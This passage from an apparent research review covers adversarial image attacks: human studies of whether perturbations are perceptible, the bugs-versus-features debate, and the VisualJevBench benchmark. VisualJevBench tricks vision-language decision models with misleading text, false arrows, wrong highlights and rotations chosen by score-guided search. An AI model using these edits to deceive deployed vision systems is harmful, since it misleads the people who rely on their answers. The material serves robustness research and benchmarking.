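| Attack | Guided by | Success rate | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Flagged by GPT-4o |
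|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | Queries (labels) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | Gradients | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF (colour) | Gradients | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | Gradients | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | Gradients | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA (diffusion) | Gradients | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

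All six attacks failed the test. AdvPP had the smallest gap between real and altered pictures, at 1.1 points, which was still more than five times the margin. Gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points on a four-point range leave little doubt that people could see the changes, even though failing this kind of test usually means only that similarity is unproven.

AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real pictures, which they rated lower than the other four groups did. These two groups took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 for the others, probably because they had to look more carefully.

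The changes were easier to spot than they would be in ordinary life because participants saw examples of altered pictures beforehand, and half the pictures they rated were altered. The changes may also have been larger because the attacks targeted an adversarially trained network rather than an ordinary one.

SCOOTER provides little evidence about query-based attacks, because only one of the six attacks it tested, random colour shifts, was guided by queries. That attack had a low success rate, but the same method succeeded on about 94% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so the result depends heavily on the target. AdvFlow, Latent-HSJA and Chen and colleagues' diffusion attack have not been put through SCOOTER's test.

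The results cast doubt on the automatic measures used to evaluate such attacks. Of the six sets of images, NCF's were by far the closest to real photographs on a distance closely related to FID, yet people rated them the most obviously altered. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, and even the best one's correlation with people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.3. A good FID for a diffusion attack is therefore weak evidence that people would accept its images as real.

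GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was a better substitute for people, but only for some of the attacks. It rated each picture separately on the same scale and correctly gave positive ratings to 95.8% of real pictures. It flagged about nine in ten altered pictures from four of the attacks but missed more than a third of ACA's and most of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better. GPT-4o is useful for ruling out crude attacks early because it costs about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for the study with people. But an attack that it fails to detect still needs a test with people, who on average rated AdvPP's pictures as altered.

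An image can fail SCOOTER's test and still be valid. A purple dog, for example, looks "definitely modified" but is still a dog. Participants never named the object, so the study didn't test the first part of its own definition. Looking unmodified and keeping the original's meaning may also conflict. ACA had the second-smallest gap in ratings, but it draws practically a new picture, often with an abstract version of the main object. NCF may preserve more of the original's meaning despite its garish colours.

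### Checking the answer instead of the appearance

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng et al., November 2026) is a benchmark in which an attack succeeds only if the altered image remains semantically valid. It tests typed decision models, which answer a question about an image in a fixed format instead of free text. The main target, Jev, can return the probability that a statement is true, a choice among options, a score, or a box around an object. The benchmark has 800 images and four questions per image, one for each format.

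The attacker can change only the picture, using four kinds of edit:

- adding misleading text;
- adding false evidence, such as arrows or icons that point to the wrong answer;
- highlighting the wrong object;
- rotating, mirroring or tilting the picture.

The search chooses among preset values for properties such as text size, placement or angle, rather than changing individual pixels. It uses the returned probabilities and scores to decide what to try next. It needed an average of 7.2 queries per image. Without the scores, it needed 13.6 and succeeded less often.

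An edit counts only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and unambiguous and keeps the evidence for it visible. If a rotation moves an object, the benchmark moves the correct box with it. The model must also have answered correctly before the edit, and must then answer wrongly at least twice in up to three attempts, which guards against random variation in its answers.

The table shows success rates on Jev, averaged over the four kinds of edit.

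| Question | Fixed edits, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| Which option is correct? | 38.4% | 54.9% |
| What score does the picture deserve? | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Where is the object? | 33.2% | 52.0% |

Most of the successes need no search. One set of edits chosen on training images also worked on 33% of new images without further queries.

Zeng and colleagues also audited a sample of the successful attacks, checking that the answer was still correct and the evidence still visible. This takes much less work than checking every image, and researchers can use the result to correct a success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of images, and reviewers find that 10 of 100 randomly chosen successes are invalid. The rate of valid successes is then about 45%. With a sample of that size, the invalid share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5%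 to 17%, so the corrected rate would be between roughly 41% and 48%.

These success rates don't carry over to ordinary classifiers. A classifier chooses from the same list of classes every time, while a typed decision model gets a new question and new answer options with each request, so whether an edit is valid depends on the question. Mirroring a street scene, for example, changes whether a bicycle is on the left but not whether there is one. Typed decision models can also read text in images, so false text may mislead them in a way that has little to do with recognising objects.

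The benchmark doesn't require the edits to be imperceptible or natural-looking. A person would notice a false caption across a photograph but could still answer the question correctly.

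## Do the perturbations themselves carry meaning for people?

When a pattern that looks like noise changes a classifier's answer, the classifier may have a flaw, an accident of training unrelated to the classes themselves. Or the pattern may be a real sign of the new class that people ignore or can't see. Researchers call these cases "bugs" and "features". Better training might remove a bug, but a network that learns a real pattern is doing what its training rewards. If the patterns are real, people might also respond to them slightly.

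### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

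It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Suppose a faint pattern raises some of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01 in one class, and does the opposite in the other. If the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, nobody could see the pattern, but a classifier that averaged all the values with the right signs would be correct about 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.03 can turn every +0.01 into −0.02 and reverse the answer. Real pixel values aren't independent, so real patterns are less regular than this one.

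### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea as follows:

1. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class on the list.
2. Alter the image slightly with a white-box attack until an ordinary network gives it the new label.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
4. Test it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

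People would think the whole training set was mislabelled, because the images look almost the same as before. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5, an average change of about 2.3 brightness levels. Restricted ImageNet in the table is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
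| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it makes everything people can see in the image misleading. If every cat in the training set has the label "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

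This would also explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another, since both networks would have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, who had both been sceptical, successfully repeated the training experiment.

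Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of features that people do use. A simple classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so such traces explain part of the result. Goh compares this figure with 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The traces could explain a larger share of the 63.3% accuracy for CIFAR-10. But when the labels followed the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had included the fixed rule for this reason.

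Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, so the result might not be specific to adversarial images. Ilyas and colleagues answered that both results have the same explanation. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog", the second can learn that green suggests a frog, and real frogs are often green.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images without useful features. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one, by minimising

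loss of the attacked network on the target label + average loss of the other ten on the true label

The table compares this with an ordinary white-box attack on CIFAR-10, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the images, fixed rule | 23.7% | 2.5% |

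Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 on this task, but changes of 0.01 fooled the trained network on almost every image. The data contained no fragile pattern, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some adversarial images exploit bugs, and said they had never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing the bugs will not be enough while networks also rely on useful but fragile features.

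Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common each kind is in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They reproduced both training results on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule. They also ran each adversarial image and its original through four other networks of the same design. If these networks responded to the two images almost identically, the attack had probably found a bug in one particular network. The table gives the share of successful attacks for which the difference in response was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes.

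| L-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

So both kinds exist, and at common budgets white-box attacks on ordinary networks mostly find patterns that other networks also use. However, a flaw shared by all networks of one design would wrongly count as a feature under this test. Crawford and colleagues tested only gradient attacks.

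In this debate, a "feature" is a pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset, whether or not it means anything to people. The 2021 paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that small patterns that look meaningless by themselves are often entangled with patterns that robust features use. If so, people might be slightly sensitive to the small patterns.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

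Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake. They reject two common additions to this definition because either would rule out adversarial images for people. One requires the change to be imperceptible, but changing what people see is a perceptible change. The other defines a mistake as any answer that differs from people's, which would make people right by definition. The researchers instead took the label people gave the original picture as correct, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change it for someone with unlimited time.

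Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. The participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 brightness levels, enough to be visible. The researchers computed them with gradients from ten networks, after adding a blur that imitates the eye.

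Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so as a control they also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than with the control: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. A later analysis, apparently of the same data, put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

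In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time, which poor image quality alone can't explain.

### Guessing what the machine saw

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) gave people as much time as they wanted and, in most of its eight experiments, asked them to guess which label a machine had given an image. The main image set was 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool the network AlexNet. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, 98% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% still did.

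These percentages are the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that with 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough to put someone above chance, so about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

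| Images | Choices | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 2 labels | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in a corner | 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

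People do better than chance in every row, but often not by much. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to guess if the alternatives are unrelated objects but much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when given four random labels and 28.5% when given four plausible ones, close to the 25% expected by chance. When Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images with a gradient attack, agreement was no better than chance.

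Most of these images were not altered photographs, and the altered photographs and digits had visible changes. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher the usual faint perturbations.

### Faint changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested such perturbations directly. They changed pixel values by 2 to 16 brightness levels, using gradients from several networks. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Almost 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

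- In the first, one version of a cat picture, for example, was altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
- In the second, one version was altered towards a different class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In the third, the two versions were altered towards two different classes, and the question alternated between those classes.

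In the third experiment, people's choice from the same pair depended on the question, so they were not simply choosing the sharper or less damaged picture. In all three experiments, people chose the version favoured by the networks more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even with a perturbation of 2 levels.

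In another experiment, people preferred perturbations made with a transformer-like network to those made with a convolutional one. The transformer-like network's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges.

### Why a bias is not a mistake

In the third experiment, with a change of 2 levels, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If both follow the perturbation on some trials and guess on the rest, people follow it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

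An effect this small is not noticeable in one person's everyday judgements. Reliably distinguishing 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 answers, so the experiment could detect the effect only by combining many people's choices.

Asking people which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat also doesn't show what they would normally say they see. They can follow a faint hint without believing that either picture shows a cat. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered images, even with perturbations of 16 levels. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog to people without their taking it for one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label either way.

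These pictures are therefore still valid under the definition used for adversarial images. The bias suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns, but it does not make the network's new label correct.

### Perturbations from robust networks

In their 2023 "wormholes" study, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much larger effect on people, but only with perturbations from adversarially trained networks. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features.

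*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar difference in models of the brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It used existing brain scans and did not test what people thought they saw.

Even so, the robust networks tested by Reznik and colleagues agreed with people only about half the time on pictures designed to make those networks disagree, even when all ten raters gave the same answer. On pictures designed to make other networks disagree, the same models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. Much of the disagreement with people was therefore specific to the network under attack, as one would expect if the search had found that network's peculiarities.

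### What carries over to query-based attacks

None of these experiments tested whether perturbations from a query-based attack on a photograph bias people towards the new label. The faint perturbations were all computed from gradients, mostly from several networks at once. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a "black-box" attack, but they mean that they tested the finished images on a network they had not used to make them.

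The score-based search by Reznik and colleagues came closest, but it created new pictures instead of altering existing ones. It tried up to 11,000 pictures per run, with 22 in each of up to 500 rounds. Panebianco and colleagues showed people images from Square Attack and SimBA, but asked only how altered the images looked.

The results on perturbation size apply most directly to query-based attacks. The usual budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels, within the range that Veerabadran and colleagues tested. Their participants could still name most of the objects at 16 levels, which supports the view that most images perturbed within this budget remain valid. Squares and stripes differ in texture from gradient perturbations, though, and could hide small details that gradient perturbations leave visible.

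Any tendency for people to see the new label in the image is probably weaker for an untargeted query-based attack on one ordinary network. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that an altered picture of a cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks to make it, although they based this on a single picture. Query-based attacks also usually stop as soon as the label changes, so they don't strengthen the signs of the new class any further.

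Square Attack chooses its random stripes before its first query, so they contain no information about the network or the new class, even though they often fool VGG-16 by themselves. The squares it adds later carry some information, since the attack keeps only those that lower the margin. DPAttack derives its starting sign pattern from the photograph's statistics, so that pattern isn't aimed at a particular wrong class either.

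The human results apply more directly to attacks that use gradients from surrogate models, especially from several at once. The findings on robust networks may also apply to query-based attacks on those networks, because the search has to cross the same decision boundary. In targeted label-only attacks, what people recognise is often just left over from the starting photograph.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could train a network on Square Attack images labelled with their new classes, as Ilyas and colleagues did with gradient attacks, to see whether the squares contain useful features. They could also show people pairs of these images and ask which looks more like the new class. The control perturbation would have to be flipped from left to right, because turning vertical stripes upside down leaves them unchanged.
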